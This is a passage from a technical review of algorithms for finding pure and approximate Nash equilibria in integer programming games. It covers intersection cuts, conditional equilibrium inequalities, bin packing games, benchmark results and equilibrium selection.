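2. Find a convex set that has the current solution in its interior but no equilibrium there. Here, the set is s ≤ 2 and η₁ ≥ 0. At any integer profile in its interior, at most one rival takes item 1, so player 1 could take it at a cost of 0, yet η₁ is above 0. At an equilibrium, η₁ would equal player 1's cost.
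3. Follow each edge of the cone until it leaves the set. Lowering η₁ leads to the point s = 0, η₁ = 0, and raising s leads to s = 2, η₁ = 2.
4. Draw the cut through these exit points, which gives η₁ ≤ s.

The cut removes only points of the cone that lie in the interior of the set, so it cannot remove an equilibrium. It raises the minimum of the relaxed problem from −5 to −3, whereas a simple cut that excludes only the current profile raises it to −4.

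Step 2 relies on s being a whole number at every equilibrium. If s could be fractional, the set could not extend beyond s = 1, where player 1's deviation stops being feasible. Duguet and colleagues therefore require shared constraints to take integer values at equilibria. They also require costs and constraints to be convex in the rivals' strategies. The cone in step 1 is available if the constraints are linear and the players' total cost is linear or concave, because the node then has an optimal solution at a corner. Purely integer games meet all these conditions if the constraints have integer coefficients and each player's cost is linear and depends only on their own variables.

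### Shallow cuts and the fallback

Successive intersection cuts can remove less and less. After each cut, the next solution may lie just beyond it, and the edges of the new cone may leave the equilibrium-free set almost immediately. The algorithm can then add cuts at one node forever, a problem that also occurs in ordinary integer programming. One test run by Duguet and colleagues stopped early because many increasingly shallow cuts at a single node had made the calculations unstable.

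In games whose only equilibrium is irrational, intersection cuts alone can never be enough.

Duguet and colleagues add a fallback for games in which each player's options depend only on the rivals' integer variables. The algorithm counts how often each combination of integer values appears as a solution. When the count passes a set limit, the algorithm branches until one node fixes all the integer variables at those values and the other nodes cover the remaining combinations.

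Within the fixed node, a deviation that is feasible at one profile is feasible at every profile, so best-response cuts become valid again. The node restricts only the profile, so a player can still deviate to other integer values. If each combination of integer values allows only finitely many best-response sets, the node needs finitely many cuts. The algorithm then stops, because bounded integer variables have finitely many combinations.

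The fallback does not help if players divide a shared capacity into fractional amounts. A player's options then change continuously with the rivals' choices, even when all the integer variables are fixed. This happens in the earlier example with an irrational split of capacity.

### Conditional equilibrium inequalities

Hao and colleagues keep the ordinary equilibrium inequality but add a term that switches it off when the deviation is infeasible. Let x̂ᵖ be the deviation and πᵖ the player's cost. The conditional equilibrium inequality is

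πᵖ(x) ≤ πᵖ(x̂ᵖ, x⁻ᵖ) + Mδ.

The switch δ is 0 if x̂ᵖ is feasible against x⁻ᵖ and at least 1 otherwise. M is at least the player's highest possible cost. This is the ordinary inequality when δ = 0, and it always holds when δ ≥ 1 because costs are nonnegative.

For player 1's deviation to 4 in the first example, the inequality becomes

(6 − x₁)x₂ ≤ 2x₂ + 24δ,

since player 1's cost is at most 24. If δ is binary, the constraints 1 + 2δ ≤ x₂ ≤ 2 + 2δ force it to be 0 when x₂ is 1 or 2 and 1 when x₂ is 3 or 4. At (3,3), the inequality requires only that 9 ≤ 30, so the equilibrium remains. At (3,2), it requires that 6 ≤ 4, which correctly excludes a profile where player 1 could gain. A solver also needs extra variables to replace the product x₁x₂ with a linear expression.

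The three-player example shows how conditional inequalities differ from intersection cuts. Here M = 1, and δ equals 1 only when both rivals take item 1. The conditional inequality then limits player 1's cost to δ.

| Rivals who take item 1 | Player 1's lowest possible cost | Limit from the intersection cut | Limit from the conditional inequality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
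| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Hao and colleagues prove that a jointly feasible profile is a pure equilibrium exactly when it satisfies all the conditional inequalities. At an equilibrium, the inequality for a feasible deviation holds by definition, and the one for an infeasible deviation holds because M relaxes it. At any other jointly feasible profile, some player has a feasible deviation with a lower cost, and the profile violates the inequality for that deviation because the switch is 0.

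The Generalized Zero-Regret algorithm extends ZERO Regrets to these games. It computes each best response among the strategies that the rivals' choices leave feasible, and it adds conditional inequalities instead of ordinary ones. It works in a single branch-and-cut tree instead of solving a new integer program in every round. It records each equilibrium it finds as the best so far and continues the search.

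The inequalities are valid throughout the tree, so the solver never has to discard one. An intersection cut may rely on the branching decisions that led to its node, so it is guaranteed to be valid only below that node. However, the simpler approach requires all variables to be bounded integers, and requires linear expressions for the costs and switches.

### Bin packing games

In an integer-splittable bin packing game, each player has an item of whole-number size and splits it in whole units among several bins. Each bin has a capacity and a fixed cost, which its users share in proportion to the units they put in it. A player with xⱼ units in a bin of cost cⱼ and total load tⱼ pays cⱼxⱼ/tⱼ. The bins could be trucks that several firms fill together. Hao and Michini introduced these games in 2025.

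Sharing costs in this way encourages a player to concentrate units in one bin. Suppose a bin costs 12 and the rivals have 4 units in it. A player pays 2.4 for 1 unit, 4 for 2 and 6 for 4. Each extra unit costs less than the one before, so the player's cost is concave in the number of units.

A concave function on a polytope reaches its minimum at a corner. Given the rivals' loads, the corners of a bin packing player's feasible set are the divisions that leave spare room in at most one of the bins the player uses. These corners are integer points, so the player can choose them.

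An allocation is not an equilibrium if a player has units in two bins with spare room and shares at least one of those bins with someone else. The player could move a unit in either direction between the two bins. Because the player's cost is strictly concave in a shared bin, the changes in cost from the two moves add up to a negative number, so at least one of the moves saves money. For example, suppose two such bins cost 12 each, split in proportion to use, and the player has 2 units in each while the rivals have 4 in each. The player pays 8, and moving one unit to the other bin lowers this to about 7.54.

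The exception is a player who is alone in both bins. A sole user pays the full cost of a bin however many units it contains, so moving a unit doesn't change the player's cost unless it empties a bin. Hao and colleagues show that, when all bins have the same capacity, one can rearrange any equilibrium so that every player is at a corner and pays the same as before. For example, if bins hold 5 units, a player with 3 units in one bin and 4 in another can fill one and leave 2 units in the other. This does not make the bins more attractive to rivals.

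The algorithm can therefore require each player to use at most one bin with spare room. This may exclude some equilibria, but if any exist, it keeps one with the lowest total cost, so if the search finds nothing, there is no equilibrium.

A cost share is a ratio of variables, so the solver needs a different representation. Hao and colleagues use one binary variable for each combination of a player, a bin, the player's units in the bin and the bin's total load. These variables also show whether a deviation fits. Suppose a bin has capacity 5 and a current load of 4, and a player considers changing its own total there to 3 units. If 2 of the current 4 units are the player's, the rivals have 2 and the deviation fits. If 1 is the player's, the rivals have 3 and the deviation does not fit. The number of variables grows with both the capacities and the item sizes, which limits the games the method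 can handle.

### A bin packing game without a pure equilibrium

Some bin packing games have no pure equilibrium even when all the items are the same size and all the bins are identical. Suppose five players each have an item of size 5, and there are four bins, each with capacity 8 and cost 1. The items total 25 units and three bins hold only 24, so the players need all four bins.

In equilibrium, no player uses two bins that both have spare room. If the player shares one of them, the argument above gives a profitable move, and if the player is alone in both, one of the bins can hold all the player's units. At least one bin must be full, because otherwise every player would use a single bin, and two items of size 5 would have to fit into one bin of capacity 8.

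The emptiest bin must contain exactly one whole item. A player alone in it with fewer than 5 units pays 1 for that bin and more for the rest of the item elsewhere, so they would pay less by putting the whole item in the emptiest bin. If several players share the bin, the one with the fewest units in it would pay less by moving them to another bin that has spare room and is at least as full.

The other three bins contain 20 units, with at least 5 in each and at least one bin full. There are two possibilities:

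- **Loads of 8, 7 and 5.** By the same reasoning, the second bin with 5 units also contains one whole item. The other three players divide their 15 units between the bins with 8 and 7, so at least one has 3 or more units in the bin with 7. If the player has 3 there, they cost 3/7, and moving them to a bin with 5 units lowers this to 3/8. A player with 4 or 5 units there can save by spreading them over both bins with 5.
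- **Loads of 8, 6 and 6.** Anyone with 1 or 2 units in a bin with 6 would save by moving them to the other one. If nobody has so few, four players each have 3 units in a bin with 6 and 2 units in the full bin. Each pays 3/6 + 2/8 = 3/4, but moving the 3 units to the bin with 5 lowers the cost to 3/8 + 2/8 = 5/8.

In every case, at least one player wants to change strategy, so the game has no pure equilibrium. Hao and Michini had already proved this, and no other such game was known before Hao and colleagues ran their tests.

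### Tests on 3,300 games

Hao and colleagues tested the Generalized Zero-Regret algorithm on four kinds of game, with a limit of ten minutes per game. They first ran the random-restart search described earlier to find a starting profile for the algorithm. A best response never breaks a shared constraint, because only one player moves at a time and that player can choose only strategies that satisfy the constraint given the others' choices.

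In regular bin packing games, all items have the same size and all bins are identical. In the network games, players send whole units of flow and share the cost of each link in proportion to use. In the knapsack games, only a limited number of players can take each item. In the table, the best equilibrium is the one with the lowest total cost.

| Game | Games | Equilibrium found | Proved best | Proved to have none | Average time |
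|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bin packing, regular | 842 | 820 | 818 | 15 | 8.4 s |
| Bin packing, varied sizes | 842 | 842 | 839 | 0 | 6.1 s |
| Network, loose capacities | 64 | 64 | 63 | 0 | 37.4 s |
| Network, tight capacities | 64 | 64 | 58 | 0 | 94.9 s |
| Knapsack, published benchmark | 1,260 | 1,260 | 1,260 | 0 | 0.15 s |
| Knapsack, up to 50 players | 156 | 156 | 129 | 0 | 126.2 s |
| Knapsack, positive interactions | 24 | 24 | 22 | 0 | 68.0 s |
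| Knapsack, some negative interactions | 24 | 16 | 9 | 0 | 386.4 s |
| Knapsack, more negative interactions | 24 | 11 | 8 | 1 | 386.6 s |

The algorithm found an equilibrium in 3,257 games and proved it to be socially optimal in 3,206 of them. In the other 51, it ran out of time before proving this. It found no equilibrium in 43 games, of which it proved that 16 have none and left 27 undecided. Hao and colleagues report in their abstract a socially optimal equilibrium in all but 43 games, but this counts the 51 games in which the algorithm did not prove optimality.

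The random-restart search alone found an equilibrium in 3,251 games, so the exact algorithm mainly added proof of which equilibria were best and which games had none.

Of the 16 proofs of nonexistence, 15 concern regular bin packing games. In each of these games, there are fewer bins than players and each item takes up more than half a bin, so some players have to split their items. The sixteenth proof concerns a two-player knapsack game with 50 items and interactions of both signs. The proofs depend on a solver that works with small numerical tolerances, and Hao and colleagues did not recheck them in exact arithmetic.

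With each player limited to one bin with spare room, the average time in the regular games fell from 13.0 to 8.4 seconds, and the number of nonexistence proofs rose from 9 to 15. The two sets of runs started from different random profiles, which may account for part of the difference. Weaker inequalities that every equilibrium satisfies did not help in the other cost-sharing games, where the average time rose from 5.4 to 6.1 seconds for bin packing with varied sizes and from 61.1 to 66.1 seconds for the network games.

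### The speed comparison with branch-and-cut

The 1,260 benchmark games come from Duguet and colleagues. Each game has two to four players and 5 to 50 items, and each player's cost depends only on the items that player takes. Hao and colleagues ran their algorithm on the same games. To match the task of branch-and-cut, they gave their algorithm no starting profile, ran it on a single processor thread and stopped it at the first equilibrium.

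Hao and colleagues' algorithm found an equilibrium in all 1,260 games, in an average of 0.066 seconds. They report that branch-and-cut solved 471 of the games within an hour each. On those 471, the median ratio of branch-and-cut's solution time to the new algorithm's was 139. The new algorithm never needed more than 172 inequalities, while branch-and-cut averaged 41,275 cuts and reached 233,309 in one game, though the researchers caution that the two counts are not directly comparable.

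The count of 471 comes from runs with an older version of the Gurobi solver. With a newer version, Duguet and colleagues report solving 430 of the games, or 34%, in the November 2026 version of their paper. This makes little difference to the comparison.

In the benchmark, no player's cost depends on the rivals' choices. The total cost with its sign reversed is therefore an exact potential, so any profile with the lowest total cost is an equilibrium. One ordinary integer program finds such a profile in 0.06 seconds on average, without any equilibrium inequalities. Hao and colleagues acknowledge this and say that the benchmark measures the overhead of generating redundant inequalities, not the ability to select among equilibria.

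The order of the search probably explains part of the gap. Before branch-and-cut adds any cuts, its estimates are constants, so each node minimizes the total cost. If the algorithm always processed the node with the lowest minimum, the first integer profile it reached would have the lowest total cost, and in these games that profile is an equilibrium. Duguet and colleagues instead search depth-first, which can lead to a worse profile and many cuts around it. They expect better search rules would help but leave them to later work.

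In the same November version, Duguet and colleagues reply that the newer method "performs substantially better on this pure-integer benchmark", which they attribute to its specialization. They add that the benchmark consists of potential games, for which minimizing the potential or running best-response dynamics would most likely outperform their own method. The two groups agree on the result and agree that the benchmark is an easy case for methods that exploit its structure.

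Intersection cuts help branch-and-cut. The algorithm solved 26% of the same games with simple cuts that each exclude one profile, and the general bilevel solver MibS solved 21%. Intersection cuts helped less here than best-response cuts did in knapsack games without shared constraints.

On this evidence, conditional inequalities are the better choice for purely integer games. The bin packing results support this because those games need not have a potential function, but neither paper runs both methods on them. The newer conditional-inequality method requires every variable to be an integer, whereas branch-and-cut can handle some games with continuous variables.

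Duguet and colleagues test one such game, in which players send whole units of data through a network. A central authority tries to set a price for each link so that the load on every link stays within a target and any link below its target is free. Prices are continuous, so the Generalized Zero-Regret algorithm does not apply. Given up to an hour per game, branch-and-cut found an equilibrium in about 40% of 450 games and proved that five had none. It solved 85% of the games with two players and ten nodes, but only 2.5% of those with ten players and 20 nodes.

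## Approximate equilibria and the choice among several

Some of the bin packing games above have no pure equilibrium, while one of the lot-sizing games has 70 equilibria. If a game has none, one can look for a profile in which no player could gain much by deviating. If it has several, predicting or recommending an outcome requires choosing among them.

### Additive and multiplicative approximation

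The ε-equilibrium, which the sampled generation method uses to decide when to stop, is an additive approximation in which no player can gain more than ε by deviating. A multiplicative approximation limits the ratio of costs instead. For α ≥ 1, a profile is an α-equilibrium if each player's cost is at most α times the cost of their best response. With α = 1.05, a player whose best response would cost 100 can have a cost of at most 105. When α = 1, the equilibrium is exact.

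Adding a constant to a player's costs leaves their best responses unchanged, so it does not affect exact equilibria or ε, but it does change α. In the two-item example, let each player's cost be c minus their payoff. In each of the four profiles where both players take an item, one player could lower their cost from c − 1 to c − 2. The other five profiles are less stable.

| Constant c | Cost before and after the deviation | Smallest ε | Smallest α |
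|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 and 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 and 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 11 | 10 and 9 | 1 | 1.11 |
| 101 | 100 and 99 | 1 | 1.01 |

With c = 2, the deviation has cost 0, so no finite α is large enough. By contrast, multiplying all costs by 10 raises ε to 10 and leaves α unchanged. The additive measure therefore depends on the unit of cost, and the multiplicative measure depends on where zero is set.

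In bin packing, players pay costs, so zero has a natural meaning. Knapsack players maximize payoffs, so Hao and colleagues have to choose a constant c that keeps costs nonnegative. They use the sum of the player's item values and positive interaction terms, which gives c = 4 in the two-item example. If a player has room for only a few of the items, this constant is far larger than any payoff they could get, which pushes α towards 1.

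Duguet, Harks and colleagues (2025) combine the two measures in *Branch-and-Cut for Computing Approximate Equilibria of Mixed-Integer Generalized Nash Games*, requiring each player's cost to be at most α times the best-response cost plus an additive tolerance β. If best-response costs are negative, the best-response cost must be divided by α instead. For example, with a best-response cost of −10, α = 1.25 and β = 0, multiplying gives an upper bound of −12.5, which the player cannot reach, while dividing gives −8. Neither version makes sense when the sign of the best-response cost depends on the rivals' strategies.

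### The smallest factor

Let α* be the smallest α for which an α-equilibrium exists. It equals 1 exactly when the game has a pure equilibrium.

The bin packing game from the previous section, in which five players each split 5 units among four bins of capacity 8 and cost 1, has no pure equilibrium, but it has an approximate one. Suppose player 1 puts everything in the first bin, player 2 puts 3 units in the first bin and 2 in the second, and player 3 puts everything in the second. Players 4 and 5 each put everything in a bin of their own. Player 3 pays 5/7, or about 0.714, but could pay 3/8 + 2/7, or about 0.661, by splitting the units between the bins of players 4 and 5. No other player can pay less by deviating. The profile is therefore an α-equilibrium with α equal to the ratio of player 3's two costs, 40/37, or about 1.081.

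To find out whether another profile does better, Hao and colleagues use bisection:

1. Set the lower bound to 1 and the upper bound to the smallest factor that the random-restart search has reached.
2. Run the Generalized Zero-Regret algorithm with α halfway between the bounds. In each conditional inequality, the player's cost may now be up to α times the cost of the deviation.
3. If the algorithm finds an α-equilibrium, lower the upper bound to α. If it proves that there is none, raise the lower bound to α.
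4. Repeat until the bounds are close enough.

This works because an α-equilibrium is also an equilibrium for any larger α. In the example, the bounds started at 1 and 1.081, so the first test used α ≈ 1.041. After seven tests and 7.8 seconds, the bounds were 1.080 and 1.081, so no profile is noticeably more stable than the one above.

If a test runs out of time, neither bound changes, so the number of tests is a poor measure of how close the search has come to α*.

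### Results for games without a known equilibrium

Hao and colleagues applied bisection to the 22 bin packing games in which they had found no exact equilibrium, allowing ten minutes for each test. They bracketed α* to within 0.01 in seven games, all with five players and four bins. In eight more, they had proved that no exact equilibrium exists but could not raise the lower bound above 1. The upper bounds for these eight were between 1.013 and 1.037. The other seven games have no certified lower bound, so they may have an exact equilibrium.

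The upper bounds for all 22 games range from 1.009 to 1.081, and most are below 1.05. Even at 1.081, no player could cut their cost by more than 7.5%, so a modest switching cost would be enough to stop anyone from changing strategy.

Lower bounds are harder to obtain because the algorithm has to drop one of its rules when α is above 1. That rule limits each player to one bin with spare room and is valid only for exact equilibria. Without it, nonexistence is harder to prove. In one game with seven players and six bins, seven tests took an hour and lowered the upper bound from 1.073 to 1.037, but never raised the lower bound.

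A longer random-restart search found exact equilibria in five of 21 knapsack games with negative interactions. The upper bounds for the other 16 lie between 1.001 and 1.034, but these figures depend on the added constants and can't be compared with those for bin packing.

### Approximation with continuous variables

Duguet and colleagues adapt their branch-and-cut method, which can handle some continuous variables, to approximate equilibria. The new version minimizes the largest violation by any player instead of total regret. If ξᵖ is an estimate of player p's current cost and ηᵖ an estimate of their best-response cost, the algorithm minimizes a number λ that satisfies

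λ ≥ (ξᵖ − β)/α − ηᵖ for every player p.

A sum over the players would not work here, because a player well within the tolerance has a negative term, which could cancel another player's violation.

The search tree works as before, with λ as the objective. Estimating both the current cost and the best-response cost keeps the problem at each node linear, as intersection cuts require, even if the costs are nonlinear.

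The method finds the smallest α for a given β by binary search in a single tree. When it finds an approximate equilibrium and tries a smaller α, it can keep the tree, because a node with no equilibrium at the larger α has none at the smaller one. When a test fails, the method raises α and returns to the nodes it saved at its last success.

The December 2026 version of the paper reports tests with β = 1 and a time limit of one hour per game. A game counts as solved if the method finds the smallest α to within 0.01.

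| Game | Games | Solved with a new tree for each α | Solved with a single tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integer flows with continuous prices | 450 | 55 | 73 |
| Concave quadratic costs | 270 | 96 | 103 |

The flow games are the network pricing games of the previous section, with separate capacity limits instead of shared ones. The central authority that sets prices had to play an exact best response. In 247 of the 450 games, the run ended without a result for even the first test, at α = 10. That requirement is very weak because costs in these games are negative or zero, so a player needs only about a tenth of the best available payoff to meet it.

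In the quadratic games, two to four players each choose three to ten integers, and each player's feasible choices depend on what the rivals choose. The method found an approximate equilibrium in 236 of the 270 games. It also proved that 107 have no equilibrium at α = 1, even with the additive tolerance, and that 26 need an α above 10.

Approximate equilibria are still hard to compute in the worst case. Suppose two players must each send one unit through a directed network in which every link can carry only one unit. Any feasible profile gives two paths with no link in common, and finding such paths is NP-hard. Duguet and colleagues point out that computing an α-approximate equilibrium is therefore hard for every constant α.

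### Nonlinear payoffs

Approximation can also help when equilibria exist but best responses are hard to compute. *Computing Approximate Nash Equilibria for Integer Programming Games* (Duguet, Carvalho and colleagues, 2024) replaces the curved part of each payoff with linear pieces, so that a solver for piecewise linear problems can find the best responses.

They split a player's payoff into a part that depends only on the player's own strategy and a part that involves the rivals' strategies. They approximate only the first part, because approximating the second would put the rivals' variables into the player's constraints and make the player's available strategies depend on the rivals' choices.

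Suppose the approximate payoff Π̂ is always within δ of the true payoff Π. In an equilibrium x of the approximate game, any deviation by player p to x̂ᵖ satisfies

Π(x) ≥ Π̂(x) − δ ≥ Π̂(x̂ᵖ, x⁻ᵖ) − δ ≥ Π(x̂ᵖ, x⁻ᵖ) − 2δ.

So x is a 2δ-equilibrium of the original game. The same argument covers mixed strategies. If x is only an ε-equilibrium of the approximate game, it is a (2δ + ε)-equilibrium of the original.

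For example, five straight pieces of length 2 can approximate x² between 0 and 10 to within 0.5, which guarantees a 1-equilibrium. Using fifty pieces reduces the error to 0.005 and makes the guarantee a hundred times as tight, but it also makes each best-response problem larger.

The direct version of the method builds one fine approximation and runs the sampled generation method on it. A two-level version first solves a coarse approximation and uses its equilibrium as a starting point for the fine one. The run on the fine approximation took fewer than five rounds.

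Duguet and colleagues tested both, with a target of ε = 0.0001, on 1,620 games in which online retailers choose which markets to enter, how much to sell and how much to spend on cybersecurity. Each method solved every game with up to four retailers and between 92% and 96% of those with five to seven. The table gives geometric mean times for these larger games.

| Cost of cybersecurity | Original payoffs | Direct approximation | Two-level approximation |
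|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse square root | 1.6 s | 3.9 s | 2.6 s |
| Logarithmic | 5.1 s | 3.2 s | 2.2 s |
| Nonconvex | 47.5 s | 7.7 s | 5.7 s |

Approximation helps when the original best-response problem is hard. For the inverse square root, a solver can handle the exact problem efficiently, and approximating the function with straight pieces only adds work. The gap in the nonconvex case may be partly due to the software, because the exact runs there used a noncommercial solver and the approximate runs used a commercial one.

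### The price of stability and the price of anarchy

When a game has several equilibria, their total costs can differ widely. The price of stability is the total cost of the best equilibrium divided by the lowest total cost of any profile. The price of anarchy uses the worst equilibrium instead. When players maximize payoffs rather than minimize costs, one inverts both ratios so that they are still at least 1.

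In the kidney exchange example where one country has two pairs, one equilibrium gives four transplants, the maximum, and another gives two. The price of stability, measured in transplants, is 1 and the price of anarchy is 2.

Adding a constant also changes these prices. In the two-player knapsack game used to illustrate ZERO Regrets, the highest total payoff is 8 and the only pure equilibrium has a total of 5, so both prices are 1.6. With the constants of Hao and colleagues, 13 and 6, the corresponding total costs are 11 and 14, and both prices fall to 1.27.

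Hao and colleagues divided the cost of the best equilibrium they found by the lowest total cost, and the table gives the average of these ratios.

| Game | Average ratio |
|---|---|
| Bin packing, regular | 1.000 |
| Bin packing, varied sizes | 1.000 |
| Network, loose capacities | 1.005 |
| Network, tight capacities | 1.015 |
| Knapsack, no interactions | 1.000 |
| Knapsack, positive interactions | 1.012 |
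| Knapsack, some negative interactions | 1.057 |
| Knapsack, more negative interactions | 1.072 |

The price of stability is low in these games. For regular bin packing it is 1, because every equilibrium uses the smallest possible number of bins and all bins have the same cost. The price of anarchy is then also 1, provided an equilibrium exists. The last two rows are less certain because they leave out the games with no known equilibrium, and because in ten of the 27 games they include, the search ended without proof that it had found the best equilibrium.

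The study does not measure the price of anarchy for the other classes. ZERO Regrets could compute it for pure equilibria by looking for the equilibrium with the lowest total payoff instead of the highest.

### Selecting an equilibrium

When Dragotto and Scatamacchia select the equilibrium with the highest total payoff, they imagine a central authority that suggests a solution the players have little or no reason to refuse.

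The total payoff doesn't show how the payoffs are divided among the players, and more than one equilibrium may have the same total. In the earlier two-technology example from Crönert and Minner, player A gets 10 and player B gets 1 if both choose technology 2, and the payoffs are reversed if both choose technology 1, so both pure equilibria have a total of 11.

Harsanyi and Selten's payoff dominance criterion favours an equilibrium that is better for every player than any other. Neither pure equilibrium is better for both A and B, so this criterion does not decide between them either. *Semi-infinite models for equilibrium selection* (2024) uses a weaker requirement, that no other equilibrium dominates the selected one, which both pure equilibria meet. It also extends the idea to games with interdependent strategy sets.

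Crönert and Minner instead select the most likely equilibrium, which may be mixed. They estimate each equilibrium's probability with Harsanyi's 1995 theory, which starts from a player's possible beliefs about the rival's choice. Technology 2 is A's best response whenever B chooses it with probability above 1/11. It is therefore best for 10/11 of A's possible beliefs, and technology 1 is best for the other 1/11. These shares measure A's incentive to use each technology. In general, the method transforms the sets of beliefs before measuring them, but in this example the transformation doesn't change the shares.

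In the mixed equilibrium, A chooses technology 1 with probability 1/11 and technology 2 with probability 10/11. The incentive for this mixture is the average of the two shares with the same weights:

(1/11)² + (10/11)² = 101/121.

Scaling A's three incentives to sum to 1 gives probabilities of about 5% for technology 1, 50% for technology 2 and 45% for the mixture. B's probabilities are the same with the technologies swapped. Multiplying the players' probabilities gives each pure equilibrium about 2.5% and the mixed one about 20.7%, so the method selects the mixed equilibrium. The published products, 2.25% and 24.55%, do not follow from these probabilities, but the ranking is the same.

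The equilibrium selected as most likely is also the worst for both players. They match only about 17% of the time, and each expects a payoff of 10/11, less than the 1 that the worse-off player gets in a pure equilibrium. In this game, an analyst who wants a forecast would therefore choose a different equilibrium from a regulator who wants a recommendation.

A method that stops at one equilibrium can miss a more likely one. In three of the six three-player knapsack games with two equilibria, the sampled generation method found the less likely equilibrium, whose estimated probabilities were 29%, 21% and 2%. In lot-sizing games with three firms and 50 periods, the equilibrium it found had an average probability of 62%, compared with 77% for the most likely one.

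### Whether the players will agree

Players may not settle on the equilibrium an analyst prefers. *Decision-Making in Competitive Environments* (Crönert, 2022) states that an equilibrium is the expected outcome only if all players can identify it and it is unique. Large integer programming games can easily fail both conditions. If A expects technology 2 and B expects technology 1, each plays their part in a different equilibrium, so their choices do not match and both get nothing. The probabilities above do not remove this problem, because they come from one theory of how players form beliefs.

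One reply is that a regulator can recommend technology 1. Once A and B both know the recommendation, A gains nothing by refusing alone, even though A would have preferred technology 2. This works only if the players listen to the regulator, and it supports using total payoff to recommend an equilibrium more than to predict which one the players will choose.

A regulator can also change the rules. The tutorial by Carvalho and colleagues describes how regulators can compare designs for kidney exchange programmes by the equilibria they lead to. Another option is to pay players not to deviate. In the knapsack game with a best total payoff of 8, each player can gain 1 by deviating from one profile with that total. Paying each player 1 to stay would cost 2 and raise the total payoff by 3 over the equilibrium.

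Without a regulator, one can report bounds over all equilibria instead of selecting one. If even the worst equilibrium gives enough transplants, it does not matter which one occurs. But the bounds depend on which equilibria are included. In the technology game, the price of anarchy is 1 over the pure equilibria and 6.05 once the mixed one is included, so an algorithm that searches only for pure equilibria would miss the worst equilibrium. The bounds also do not cover the case where the players fail to reach any equilibrium.

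A firm must choose its own strategy without being certain what its rivals will do, and even an imperfect forecast of their choices may be better than ignoring them. In a case study of hydrogen fuel stations in Munich, Crönert found that providers could raise their profits 17% by taking competitors into account.
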